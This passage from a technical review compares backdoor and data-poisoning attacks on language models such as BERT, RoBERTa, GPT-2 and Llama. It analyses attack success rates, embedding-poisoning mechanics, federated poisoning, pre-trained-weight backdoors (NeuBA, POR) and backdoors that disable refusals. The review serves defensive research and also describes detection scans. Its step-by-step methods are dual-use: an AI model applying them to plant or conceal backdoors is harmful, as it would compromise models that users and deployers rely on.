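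BERT and DistilBERT are a better test of the effect of capacity, because they share a tokenizer and pre-training text but DistilBERT has only 60% of BERT's parameters. BERT has the higher ASR in eight of the fifteen rows of the main table and DistilBERT in seven. Their averages are 0.46 and 0.45, so these results show no clear effect of capacity at this scale.

BERT and DistilBERT also provide the best test of depth, since DistilBERT has half as many layers. With clean labels, DistilBERT scores higher than BERT on the syntax trigger in two of the three tasks, although a shallow model might be expected to have trouble with a trigger as abstract as sentence structure. BERT scores higher on the style trigger in two of the three. With dirty labels, DistilBERT is about four points behind on both triggers, which could be a weak effect of depth or just noise.

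Richer pre-training is the most promising of these explanations, though the overall results do not support it. RoBERTa, which learned from ten times as much text as BERT, scores higher than BERT in only eight of fifteen rows, with an average of 0.49 against 0.46. But with style triggers, its lead is large for sentiment with dirty labels (0.926 against 0.609) and topic classification with clean labels (0.584 against 0.141). A model that has read more kinds of writing may well be better at telling biblical prose from a film review or a news item.

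This advantage may vanish for sentiment with clean labels because better pre-training has two opposing effects. It could help a model learn the trigger, but it also improves the model's performance on the task itself, which makes a trigger that agrees with the text less useful. On sentiment, RoBERTa's clean accuracy is two to four points above BERT's, and its clean-label ASR is lower for four of the five triggers. On topic classification, their clean accuracies differ by at most half a point, and RoBERTa's ASR is higher for four of the five. Dirty labels remove the second effect because the text then contradicts the label.

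This guess fits the table, but many others could too, because the table covers only five triggers on three tasks. It could be tested by giving RoBERTa a harder version of the sentiment task, for instance with parts of each review missing. If the guess is right, RoBERTa's clean-label ASR should go up.

### Claims and ordinary words as triggers

All the attacks described so far need someone to insert the trigger or rewrite the text when the model is in use. *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses triggers that occur naturally in users' texts. The trigger is a claim, meaning a statement about named people, organisations or places that evidence can confirm or refute. One example is the false report that a company called Roche Medical would launch a coronavirus vaccine the following Sunday. The poisoned model gives the wrong label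 to any text that makes the chosen claim, however it is worded.

Song and colleagues tested this attack on fake news, misinformation and political stance. Depending on the task, it flipped 84–89% of the target sentences on BERT and 86–90% on both GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The small differences between models are hard to interpret because GPT-2 received 15 copies of each poisoned example, while BERT and RoBERTa received 10. The attack goes beyond data poisoning, since the attacker also controls the whole training process and adds special loss terms.

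The gap between GPT-2 and both BERT and RoBERTa is clearer in the simpler attacks they ran for comparison. In these, the trigger is one, two or three nouns that are common in the target sentences, and the model is meant to give the wrong label when all of them appear. Across three tasks and three trigger lengths, GPT-2 has a lower ASR than BERT in all nine cases, by 6 to 18 points, and a lower ASR than RoBERTa in all nine as well. This is the most consistent difference between GPT-2 and the encoders in any of these comparisons, and it is contrary to the impression given by Lyu and colleagues' averages.

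The training settings could explain it. In the last stage of training, Song and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for GPT-2 and 0.00002 for the other two, for at most three epochs. If they also trained the word-based attacks this way, GPT-2's weights changed in smaller steps, and it may have had less opportunity to learn a rare rule. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate for each model and check that each had finished learning.

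The claim attack also depends on the task. Song and colleagues report that it did not work on short, loosely structured texts like those in SST-2, because such texts seldom contain a clear claim. Testing on SST-2, the dataset most comparisons use, would therefore have made the attack look harmless on every model.

### Poisoned participants in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the updated weights to a server, which combines them. The server never sees the training examples, so a participant can poison its own data unobserved. *How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. Between rounds 10 and 30, either 10% or 20% of the participants were malicious.

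When 10% of participants were malicious and the server only capped the size of each update, BadNets reached an ASR of 50% on BERT right after the attack began. On GPT-2, rare-word attacks reached 94% within 12 rounds. This gap may not be due to the difference between an encoder and a decoder, because the tasks and model sizes also differed. BERT classified SST-2 sentences, while GPT-2 predicted the next word in Shakespeare. The GPT-2 model was also the "Medium" version, which has 355 million parameters, three times as many as BERT.

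The attack success rate (ASR) means something different for GPT-2 than for a classifier. For GPT-2, it is the share of triggered inputs after which the model produces the attacker's chosen words. An unpoisoned model would hardly ever produce those words by chance, whereas an unpoisoned two-class classifier gives the attacker's label by chance fairly often. For one attack on BERT that used paraphrases as triggers, Kim and colleagues counted only an ASR above 50% as success.

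Comparing triggers within one model is more reliable. When the server screened out unusual updates, the success rate of the rare-word attacks on GPT-2 fell to 0%, but an attack that used sentences with profanity and hate speech as triggers still reached 70% in under ten rounds. Kim and colleagues suggest that its updates looked too much like those of honest participants to be screened out. They didn't try these sentences on BERT, where screening kept the rare-word attacks below 10%, so it is unknown whether BERT would have resisted them better.

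### Newer decoders

Work on later decoders finds much the same shifting rankings, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to small, old models. Lackner (2026), in *CS-Backdoor Attack*, poisoned Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion) with a trigger based on code-switching, or mixing two languages. Part of an English text appears in German, so a review might begin "aber eine Sache" instead of "but one thing". The attacker controls only some of the 4,000 training examples and changes their labels.

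A successful attack on SST-2 makes the poisoned model label negative reviews as positive. On MLQA, a set of questions about short passages in English and German, it makes the model answer "42" to any question. The table shows how much the ranking of the models depends on the setting.

| Task | German part | Poisoning rate | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 4B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | one random word | 5% | 0.922 | 0.476 | 0.636 |
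| Sentiment | first adjective | 5% | 0.958 | 0.886 | 0.366 |
| Sentiment | first three words | 1% | 0.244 | 0.382 | 0.458 |
| Sentiment | first three words | 5% | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.974 |
| Questions | first three words | 5% | 0.226 | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| Questions | first three words | 10% | 0.970 | 0.992 | 0.998 |

Qwen, the smallest model, is the easiest to poison with a single German word but the hardest to poison in the question task at a 5% poisoning rate. In the sentiment task at a 1% rate, or 40 poisoned examples, the ASR rises with model size. That ranking is unreliable because, without poisoning, Llama has a clean accuracy of 0.878 and Qwen 0.934. Llama's extra errors could account for much of its lead, even without a backdoor.

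A model without a backdoor will rarely answer "42" in the question task, so the gap between Qwen and the other two at a rate of 5% is real, at least for this dataset. The mixture of languages seems to be part of the reason. When Lackner used only English questions and passages, the ASR on Qwen rose from 0.226 to 0.780. In the bilingual data, many harmless questions are in German, so German words alone don't mark a poisoned example, and the model has to detect a change of language within a question. The larger models may be better at this. Doubling the poisoned examples from 200 to 400 nearly closed the gap.

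*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes benchmark results hinting that larger language models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. Lackner's question results fit this, but the single-word results on sentiment contradict it. Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of poisoned documents works at every model size, which suggests that size has no strong effect in either direction. Size may matter mainly when the trigger is hard to recognise, in which case larger models would be more vulnerable because they recognise triggers better, not because they can store more.

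Hughes, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into six larger decoders from the Llama, Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. *ToxScreen* (2026), apparently the full paper on this work, lists four backdoor effects: stopping the model from refusing harmful requests, making its answers negative in tone, making them negative only about one famous person, and making it classify a harmful prompt as safe. The attack against refusals worked in all six models and also worked on sets of harmful requests that the researchers had not used for training.

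These models differ more in how precisely they learned the trigger. Hughes and colleagues appended about 12,000 randomly chosen vocabulary entries, one at a time, to harmful requests and ranked them by how often the model complied. In most of the models the planted trigger had a high ASR, as expected. But many other tokens also worked, and in Qwen3 4B the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. Fine-tuning had made it easy to get harmful answers from that model in general. The ASR for the planted trigger alone would not show this, because a narrow backdoor and a broad loss of safety can produce the same score.

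### Side effects on unrelated tasks

A backdoor can also affect tasks that the attacker did not intend to target. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of IMDB to plant a sentiment backdoor in BERT, GPT-2 and the encoder-decoder models BART and T5. The trigger was the word "Trump" in place of the first word of a review, and the ASR was at least 99.96% on all four models. Zhang and colleagues then removed the sentiment classifier, as an attacker might before publishing the model, and trained a new classifier on top for a different task.

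In one test, the poisoned BERT sorted short texts from DBPedia into 14 categories such as company, athlete and film. It put 6.09% of ordinary texts in the category "animal", but 99.88% of texts with "Trump" as the first word. The backdoor training had moved the model's internal representations of triggered texts away from all others, and the new classifier happened to label that region "animal", though nobody had trained it to do so.

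Zhang and colleagues measure the side effect by comparing the distribution of answers with the trigger, $P$, to the distribution without it, $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P\,|\,Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The result is 0 if the trigger doesn't change how often each answer occurs. If every triggered input gets the same answer, and that answer's usual share is $q$, the result is $\log(1/q)$. For a share of 6.09% this is 2.80, close to the 2.79 measured in the DBPedia test. If there are two equally common answers and every triggered input gets the same one, the result is only 0.69, so a value of 0.6 can be a severe side effect in one task and a moderate one in another.

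The values for ten further tasks reveal a pattern that Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. These are the averages for each model, depending on which label the original backdoor was meant to produce:

| Target label of the backdoor | BERT | GPT-2 | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Negative | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

BERT and GPT-2 behave alike, although BERT is an encoder and GPT-2 is a decoder. If the direction of attention fully explained the side effects, these two models should differ more. In BART and T5, the side effects are small when the target is "positive" and large when it is "negative", but it is not clear why.

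In these tests the user trained only the new classifier and left the rest of the model unchanged. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and might weaken the side effects.

Side effects can expose a backdoor even when the model's owner doesn't know which task the attacker targeted, but an attacker can reduce them. Zhang and colleagues trained the backdoor together with four other tasks in which the trigger appeared with correct labels. This brought most side-effect values below 0.1, including on tasks outside those four, while the ASR stayed above 99.5%. It worked least well on GPT-2, where two tasks still had values of 0.36 and 0.44. GPT-2 also lost up to 4.4 points of clean accuracy on the sentiment task, while the other models lost at most about 0.7.

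Poisoning has side effects in the newer decoders too. Hughes and colleagues found that poisoned models had nearly the same accuracy as models fine-tuned on clean data on three general benchmarks, but differed by −7.5 to +10 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They also trained a model to call code safe whenever a trigger word appeared, and the same word then made it call other kinds of content safe.

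## Why editing one word embedding works on BERT but misbehaves on RoBERTa

Embedding poisoning (EP) changes only the trigger's token embedding, which in BERT is 768 of 110 million parameters, whereas training on poisoned data can change them all. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li et al., 2021) showed that changing this one embedding is enough for an attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%.

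The method reportedly goes wrong on RoBERTa, but there seems to be no published measurement of this. The claim rests on one sentence by Lyu and colleagues, and several quite different causes could explain the reported failure.

### How the edit works

Suppose the trigger is "cf" and the target class is "negative". The attacker starts with a working classifier, puts "cf" into many sentences and measures how far the model's answers are from "negative". Ordinary training would then adjust all the weights. In EP the attacker adjusts only the row of the embedding table that belongs to "cf", and after each step rescales that row to its original length:

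$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha\,\nabla_e L\big(f(x \oplus t;\,e),\,y_t\big), \qquad e \leftarrow r\,\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

Here $e$ is the trigger's embedding, $x \oplus t$ is a sentence with the trigger inserted, $y_t$ is the target class, $\alpha$ is the step size and $r$ is the embedding's original length. Rescaling keeps the length at $r$, so the updates change only the embedding's direction. Yang and colleagues added this step to conceal the edit, since an embedding much longer than its neighbours would be easy to find.

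Inputs without the trigger are unaffected because the model looks up embedding rows only for the tokens in the text, so a review without "cf" never uses the edited row. All other rows and weights are unchanged, so the model outputs exactly the same probabilities as before, and its accuracy on these inputs stays the same.

This guarantee depends on the trigger having a row of its own. If it shares a row with ordinary words, the edit affects those words too. (The guarantee also covers only classifiers. When BERT or GPT-2 predicts missing or following words, it uses the same table again to score the candidates, so the edited row can affect the output even without the trigger.)

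### Results on BERT

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on uncased BERT-base. The table shows the ASR when they tuned the embedding row on the victim's own dataset, on a dataset for a similar task, and on general text from Wikipedia. In QNLI, the model must decide whether a passage answers a question, and in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Victim's data | ASR without a backdoor | Own data | Similar data | Wikipedia text | Clean accuracy before and after |
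|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.96% | 100% | 100% (IMDb), 100% (Amazon) | 100% | 92.55%, 92.55% |
| IMDb | 8.58% | 99.24% | 95.86% (SST-2), 98.74% (Amazon) | 98.61% | 93.58%, 93.57% |
| Amazon reviews | 2.88% | 100% | 73.11% (SST-2), 99.98% (IMDb) | 99.94% | 97.03%, 97.00% |
| QNLI | 0.12% | 100% | 100% (QQP) | 100% | 91.56%, 91.56% |
| QQP | 0.06% | 100% | 100% (QNLI) | 100% | 91.41%, 91.38% |

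The tiny losses of clean accuracy probably come from texts that happen to contain the trigger, rather than from a breach of the guarantee. On the Amazon data, a loss of 0.03 percentage points is about 120 of 400,000 reviews. One of the five candidate triggers was "mb", which reviewers of computer parts might well write for "megabyte".

The Wikipedia column is the most worrying for anyone who relies on keeping training data private. The attacker needs the classifier but no examples of its task, because the edited embedding only has to push the answer towards one class, regardless of the other words. Retraining the whole model on triggered Wikipedia text worked much less well, because BERT lost what it had learned about the task and its clean accuracy was only 62.39% on SST-2 and 50.08% on IMDb.

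The one weak result, an ASR of 73.11%, came from tuning the row on SST-2 and attacking Amazon reviews. Yang and colleagues attribute this to length, because a vector tuned in sentences of about ten words has less influence in a review of about eighty. Tuning it on Wikipedia passages of more than 200 words raised the ASR on both IMDb and Amazon above 90%. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the row tuned on SST-2 did better on IMDb, whose reviews are longer still. The researchers inserted one trigger per 100 words, so most IMDb reviews contained at least two, which may have helped.

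A model can also hold several such backdoors at once. On a five-class version of the film-review data, Yang and colleagues edited five embedding rows, one for each class. Each trigger made the model predict its class nearly 100% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed at 54.59%.

The edit also survived fine-tuning. The trigger is rare in the user's data, so fine-tuning rarely updates its embedding row, although it changes the rest of the network. After three more epochs on clean data, the ASR was 100% on SST-2 and above 98% on IMDb. When the attacker prepared the model on SST-2 and the user fine-tuned it on IMDb, the ASR was 98.33% with EP but only 34.60% with ordinary data poisoning.

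Lyu and colleagues repeated the attack on BERT with a poisoning rate of 1%. On SST-2, it reached an ASR of 0.986 with dirty labels and 0.885 with clean labels, where the ordinary rare-word attack reached only 0.218. With clean labels, however, BERT needed about 26 passes through the data to first reach an ASR of 0.90, compared with 1.3 for dirty labels. This would be expected if the row learns only from the model's remaining errors, because in a clean-label attack the model already labels most of the poisoned reviews correctly and there is little left to correct.

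EP still beats the ordinary attack here, possibly because it takes larger steps. Yang and colleagues updated the row with a learning rate at least a thousand times larger than those they used to fine-tune whole models. Steps that large would wreck a network if applied to all its weights, but they are safe for a single rarely used row.

### RIPPLES and the borrowed embedding

The idea of overwriting a trigger's row is slightly older than EP. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) introduced RIPPLES, which combines two techniques and is meant to make a backdoor survive the user's fine-tuning.

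In "embedding surgery", the attacker picks ten words strongly associated with the target class, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews, and replaces the embedding of the trigger word "cf" with the average of their embeddings. The model's first layer then receives a blend of positive words wherever "cf" appears.

The other technique trains the whole model on poisoned data with an added penalty:

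$$L_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; -\nabla L_P(\theta)^{T}\,\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

$L_P$ is the loss on triggered inputs and $L_{FT}$ the loss on the user's task. A fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ changes $L_P$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla L_P^{T}\nabla L_{FT}$. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, this change is positive and the step weakens the backdoor. The penalty steers the attacker's training away from parameters where that would happen.

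RIPPLES and EP both rewrite the trigger's embedding row, but RIPPLES also changes the other weights, so it may change the model's predictions on clean inputs. This difference affects how to interpret the RoBERTa results.

On BERT, Kurita and colleagues reached an ASR of 100% for sentiment, while clean accuracy was about 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. The attack also worked when they prepared the model on reviews from a different source. The ASR was between 96.7% and 100% for toxic language, but only about 60% for spam, even with 30 trigger words in each email. They suspect that a trigger has trouble outweighing the many obvious signs of spam in these emails. Company names also worked as triggers. After an attack that used Airbnb, Nvidia and three others, the model classified every negative review containing one of these names as positive.

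When the user fine-tuned with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the ASR for sentiment fell to between 50% and 63%. Under these harsher settings, Kurita and colleagues also tested the borrowed embedding without the special training, and it still flipped 30% to 39% of negative reviews, compared with about 6% in an unpoisoned model. Even a crude average of ten words' embeddings therefore gives the trigger some influence on BERT's predictions, which makes it less surprising that a carefully tuned vector is so effective.

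### What is known about RoBERTa

Lyu and colleagues ran ten attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, but their tables show dashes for EP on RoBERTa. They write in the appendix that they did not implement it there because the method "does not perform normally on RoBERTa due to its attack mechanism". They give no ASR, clean accuracy or diagnosis. Lyu (2025) repeats the sentence two years later in a doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, without adding to it, and no other group appears to have published a replication.

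The dashes therefore mean "not run". Reading them as "resistant" would make RoBERTa seem the safest of the four models against this attack, which nobody has shown. RoBERTa is also not immune to weight poisoning in general. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, an output-representation attack reached an ASR of 0.938 on it. That attack changes the encoder layers and not the embeddings, according to *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021).

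RIPPLES did run on RoBERTa, with a poisoning rate of 1% (ASR first, then clean accuracy):

| Task and labels | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dirty | 0.203 / 0.897 | 0.394 / 0.719 | 0.490 / 0.897 |
| Sentiment, clean | 0.145 / 0.901 | 0.319 / 0.801 | 0.145 / 0.885 |
| Toxicity, clean | 0.067 / 0.950 | 0.098 / 0.922 | 0.094 / 0.949 |
| Topic, clean | 0.077 / 0.932 | 0.029 / 0.881 | 0.459 / 0.943 |

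RoBERTa's ordinary errors could fully account for both of its sentiment scores, which make it look more vulnerable than BERT. On a balanced test set, a model with a clean accuracy of 0.719 could misclassify up to 56% of one class without a backdoor, and a model with 0.801 could misclassify up to 40%. Both of RoBERTa's scores are below these limits. The same is true of BERT, whose ASR with dirty labels is 20.3%, against a limit of 20.6%. RIPPLES may have failed on both models at this poisoning rate, whereas Kurita and colleagues put triggers in half of their examples.

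RIPPLES clearly damages RoBERTa's clean accuracy. RoBERTa scores 0.931 on sentiment with the ordinary rare-word attack and dirty labels, and RIPPLES lowers this by 21 points. One failed run out of three cannot explain the drop, because if the other two had scored 0.931, the third would have had to score 0.295, far worse than guessing. Clean accuracy is also three points lower for toxicity and six points lower for topics. When Lyu and colleagues added their attention loss to RIPPLES, the ASR for sentiment with dirty labels rose to 1.000, but clean accuracy was still only 0.732.

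Both methods rewrite the trigger's embedding, but that change is unlikely to have caused the 21-point loss, so the loss is weak evidence about EP. For one embedding row to cause a loss that large, its token would have to appear in at least 386 of the 1,821 test sentences, and a rare trigger doesn't. The training of the remaining weights is a more plausible cause, perhaps because Lyu and colleagues kept settings that Kurita and colleagues had tuned for BERT.

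### How a trigger becomes tokens

The tokenizer could explain the difference, because EP assumes that each trigger corresponds to one row of the embedding matrix. Attackers usually choose the trigger from five strings, "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". Kurita and colleagues selected these because each occurs fewer than 5,000 times in a large book collection that is part of BERT's pre-training text, but this rarity does not guarantee that a given tokenizer will keep each string as a single token.

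BERT's tokenizer splits words too. In an example from the documentation of PaddleNLP, a software library for language models, "puppeteer" becomes "puppet" and "##eer", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. A two-letter trigger missing from BERT's vocabulary would likewise be split into its first letter and a continuation piece for its second.

The byte-level tokenizers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa can split the same trigger differently depending on whether a space comes before it. For example, when "tq" appears in the middle of a sentence, the tokenizer starts with a space, a "t" and a "q", and joins neighbouring units according to an ordered list of rules. The first rule in GPT-2's list joins a space and a "t", because so many English words begin with "t". The trigger then becomes a single token only if a later rule joins " t" and "q". At the very start of a text there is no space, so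 a different rule would have to join "t" and "q". If neither of these later rules exists, the trigger uses three rows of the embedding table across the two positions (" t", "t" and "q"), and other words use all three as well.

Hugging Face distributes GPT-2's vocabulary and merge list as two small files, so anyone can check how a particular trigger is tokenized in minutes. Lyu and colleagues do not report how RoBERTa tokenizes the five trigger strings. They add up the attention for the pieces of any trigger that splits, but that doesn't determine which row an embedding attack should change.

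Splitting the trigger "tq" into pieces would not necessarily stop the attack. If the attacker edits the embedding row for "q", every input containing "tq" would still use that row, which could shift the prediction towards the target class. But the attack would be less stealthy, because every other word with a separate "q" piece would shift the prediction in the same way.

If the software looked up "tq" as a whole, did not find it and returned the entry for unknown words, the attack would edit that entry's row. A byte-level tokenizer never produces an unknown token, so the model would never use the edited row and the attack would fail.

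An attacker can also edit all the pieces together. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) defines the attack on a block of rows, one for each trigger token, and tests it on DistilBERT with 100 simulated participants, ten of whom took part in each round. On a collection of newsgroup posts, one malicious participant achieved a final ASR of roughly 77% to 91%, depending on how unevenly the data were spread. Tuning the rows against several earlier versions of the shared model raised this to between 87% and 98%. The edit persisted because honest participants rarely had the trigger in their data, so their updates left its rows almost unchanged.

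### Two rows for one word

A trigger that stays whole can still have two rows, as "Hello" does in GPT-2 (15496 at the start of a text, 18435 after a space). Suppose "Hello" were the trigger and the attacker edited row 15496, the one that a simple lookup of the word returns. A sentence of 19 words, the average in SST-2, has 20 places where a word can go. If the evaluator chooses the place at random, the trigger comes first in one sentence out of 20, and only there does the model fetch the edited row. Even if the edit works perfectly, and the floor is 9%, the result is

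$$\text{ASR} = \tfrac{1}{20}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{19}{20}\cdot 0.09 \approx 0.14$$

An evaluator would see the attack's success rate fall from nearly 100% on BERT to 14% on RoBERTa, with clean accuracy unchanged. "Does not perform normally" would be a fair description, but the drop would not be due to any resistance in RoBERTa. If the attacker edited row 18435 instead, the same calculation gives about 0.95.

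### What GPT-2 says about the tokenizer

RoBERTa uses GPT-2's vocabulary and merge rules, with the entries numbered differently. The two models therefore cut a trigger into the same pieces, and any obstacle that lies in the cutting should affect both. Lyu and colleagues did run EP on GPT-2:

| Task, poisoning rate and labels | BERT | DistilBERT | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 1%, clean | 0.885 | 0.538 | 0.481 | not run |
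| Toxicity, 1%, clean | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.373 | not run |
| Topic, 1%, clean | 0.920 | 0.899 | 0.138 | not run |
| Sentiment, 90%, clean | 0.995 | 0.779 | 0.844 | not run |
| Sentiment, 90%, dirty | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | not run |

The last row is strong evidence that the tokenizer does not block the attack. GPT-2 reached an ASR of 0.999 with a clean accuracy of 0.912, so the backdoor worked and the model had not collapsed. The edit must have affected practically every triggered sentence. By the calculation above, mishandling the leading space would have limited the ASR to about 0.95 at most, assuming the trigger sometimes came first.

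The attack is weak on GPT-2 at 1%, but it still works. The sentiment score of 0.481 is well above the highest floor that GPT-2's clean accuracy allows, about 0.18. Clean accuracy was also normal on all three tasks, unlike in several other attacks on GPT-2.

DistilBERT is another reason not to attribute every gap to the tokenizer. It shares BERT's tokenizer and vocabulary, so both models split a trigger into the same pieces, but the scores for sentiment with clean labels are 0.885 and 0.538. Whatever causes this 35-point gap could also explain part of the gap between BERT and GPT-2.

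For topic classification, the problem on GPT-2 seems specific to editing a single embedding row. EP scores only 0.138, while the ordinary rare-word attack, which trains all the weights, scores 0.672. On BERT, EP scores higher than the ordinary attack, 0.920 to 0.868. EP may do worse on GPT-2 because the trigger can influence only the tokens after it, and the rest of the network cannot adapt to pass its effect on. But the result depends heavily on the task, since EP did better than the ordinary attack on GPT-2 for both sentiment and toxicity.

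The GPT-2 results don't completely rule out the tokenizer as the reason the RoBERTa results are missing. Lyu and colleagues describe their work on GPT-2 as an extension of the main experiments on the three encoders. They may have written new code for it that handled spaces and split triggers correctly, without going back to RoBERTa. In that case, the RoBERTa results would be missing because of a fixable programming error in how the earlier code handled tokenization.

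### Length, geometry and step size

GPT-2 has its own embedding table, so its results are weak evidence for or against explanations that involve the vectors themselves. EP fixes the length of the trigger's vector. BERT and RoBERTa add this vector to a position vector and a segment vector, then normalise the sum to a standard scale. If the trigger's vector is short compared with the others, changing its direction changes the sum only slightly. The attack needs a direction at length $r$ that makes the model predict the target class for nearly every sentence. Such a direction evidently exists in BERT, but RoBERTa was pre-trained differently and might not have one at the length of a typical rare word's vector.

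Lyu and colleagues' phrase "due to its attack mechanism" would fit this explanation, but it would fit the tokenizer equally well.

The borrowed embedding in RIPPLES depends on geometry in another way, because nothing restores its length. If the ten words have vectors of equal length $r$ and the average cosine between any two of them is $c$, then their mean has the length

$$\lVert \bar v \rVert = r\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + 9c}{10}}$$

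With $c = 0.3$ this is about 61% of $r$, and with $c = 0$ it is only 32%. The same method can therefore produce a strong trigger vector in one model and a weak one in another, depending on how closely words of praise cluster in each model's embedding table.

Step size could cause problems even if a suitable direction exists. An update of size $\delta$ at right angles to the vector, followed by rescaling to length $r$, turns the vector by $\arctan(\delta/r)$. The turn is 27 degrees if $\delta$ is half of $r$ and 63 degrees if $\delta$ is twice $r$. A setting that works for BERT's rows might therefore keep shorter rows oscillating or move longer ones too slowly. Lyu and colleagues kept the default settings of the original attacks, and Yang and colleagues had developed EP on BERT alone.

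None of these papers reports embedding lengths or compares embedding geometry between models, so this explanation is untested. Unlike the tokenizer explanation, however, it is specific to RoBERTa.

### Code written for BERT

Code that refers to parts of the network by their BERT names would stop with an error on RoBERTa. That seems unlikely to be the cause of the problem on RoBERTa, because DistilBERT and GPT-2 also use different names, and the researchers got the attack to run on both.

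A wrong row number is harder to notice because it doesn't cause an error. In RoBERTa's vocabulary, "Hello" is entry 31414 at the start of a text and 20920 after a space, while in GPT-2's it is 15496 and 18435. A program that used another model's number for RoBERTa would edit the row of an unrelated token. The training loss would not fall, and the attack would appear not to work on RoBERTa.

### The measurement that would decide the matter

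All these explanations predict a low or erratic ASR, so measuring RoBERTa's ASR again would not be enough to choose between them. It would be more useful to measure the share of triggered test inputs that contain the token whose embedding was edited, and the ASR on those inputs alone. An evaluator can find the share by printing the token IDs, without running the model.

| Cause | Edited row present in triggered inputs | ASR where it is present | Predictions on clean inputs |
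|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong row (missing space, unknown entry, wrong number) | rarely or never | high, or impossible to measure | almost all unchanged |
| Trigger split into shared pieces | always | possibly high | changed wherever a piece occurs |
| Length limit or step size | always | low, but rises with other settings | unchanged |
| Resistance of the model itself | always | low under all settings | unchanged |

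If the row is nearly always present and the ASR is still low, the next test is to repeat the attack without the length limit and with several step sizes. There would be good evidence that a single embedding cannot control RoBERTa only if those attacks also failed, and that evidence would still be limited to one checkpoint and a handful of triggers.

My-own-guess explanations aside, the evidence so far favours an implementation problem or unsuitable settings over real resistance.

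GPT-2 uses the same tokenizer as RoBERTa, and the backdoor worked on it. The attack's settings came from BERT. Until someone runs the test, a RoBERTa model's exposure to this attack is unknown.

The tokenizer also affects how to search for such an edit. Yang and colleagues recommend inserting every rare word in the vocabulary into a few clean test sentences and looking for words that push all the predictions into one class. Kurita and colleagues tried a similar scan on models poisoned with RIPPLES. The triggers stood out clearly for sentiment and toxicity, but less so for spam, where the attack was weaker. RoBERTa and GPT-2 use different embedding rows for a word at the start of a text and in the middle of a sentence, so a scan of these models has to try both positions.

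## Backdoors planted in pre-trained weights before fine-tuning

An attacker who publishes a poisoned copy of BERT usually doesn't know whether users will fine-tune it to sort reviews, filter spam or do something else. The attacker can't train it to output "negative" when the input contains a trigger, because the user's task may have no such label and the user hasn't yet added the layer that outputs labels. The user then trains all the weights on clean data, which may overwrite the backdoor. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

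RIPPLES and embedding poisoning (EP) mainly aim to keep fine-tuning from overwriting the backdoor, and the attacker still needs a classifier or labelled data for a similar task. Four attacks from 2021 used other methods. NeuBA and POR tie each trigger to a fixed output vector, layerwise weight poisoning (LWP) puts the backdoor in the lower layers, and BadPre corrupts the pre-training task.

An attacker can plant these backdoors by altering a public model and releasing it again, without pre-training one from scratch. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports poisoning RoBERTa-base in under 25 minutes on a single graphics card.

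### Tying a trigger to a fixed vector

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, introduced NeuBA, short for neuron-level backdoor attack. It relies on the fact that a classifier sees a text only through the model's output vector, $f(x;\theta)$. The attacker trains the model so that

$$f(x \oplus t;\,\theta) \approx v_t \quad\text{for every text } x,$$

where $t$ is the trigger and $v_t$ a vector chosen in advance. Whatever the text is about, the user's classification layer then receives almost the same input and gives the same label. To keep the model useful, the attacker continues the normal pre-training at the same time.

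The label a trigger produces depends partly on the random starting values of the user's classification layer. The same trigger can produce "spam" in one fine-tuned model and "not spam" in another. Zhang and colleagues therefore planted six triggers with vectors far apart, so that an attacker could query the finished model to find out which label each trigger produces.

POR (predefined output representation) comes from *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*. It uses the same idea but preserves normal behaviour with a frozen copy of the clean model. Training penalises any difference from this copy, except that when a trigger is present, the classification token's vector has to match the chosen vector $V$.

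POR also chooses its vectors more systematically. With two classes, the label depends on the sign of $w \cdot V + b$, where $w$ is the difference between the two rows of the classifier's matrix and $b$ the difference between its two constant terms. Replacing $V$ with $-V$ gives $-w \cdot V + b$, which has the opposite sign whenever $|w \cdot V| > |b|$. Two opposite vectors should therefore give the attacker one trigger for each label. With more classes, eight triggers with evenly spread vectors reached on average 95% of the four labels in AG's News and 68% of the nine labels in a YouTube dataset. (Eight triggers can reach at most 89% of nine labels.)

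The symmetry can fail in practice because fine-tuning moves the vectors. In *SynGhost*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2024) re-ran POR on BERT and concluded that, in two-class tasks, all of POR's triggers made the model predict the same label.

### NeuBA on BERT and RoBERTa

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on SST-2, on a set of offensive tweets and on the Enron spam emails. For each label, they averaged the attack success rates (ASR, in percent, with standard deviations) of the best trigger in each of five fine-tuning runs.

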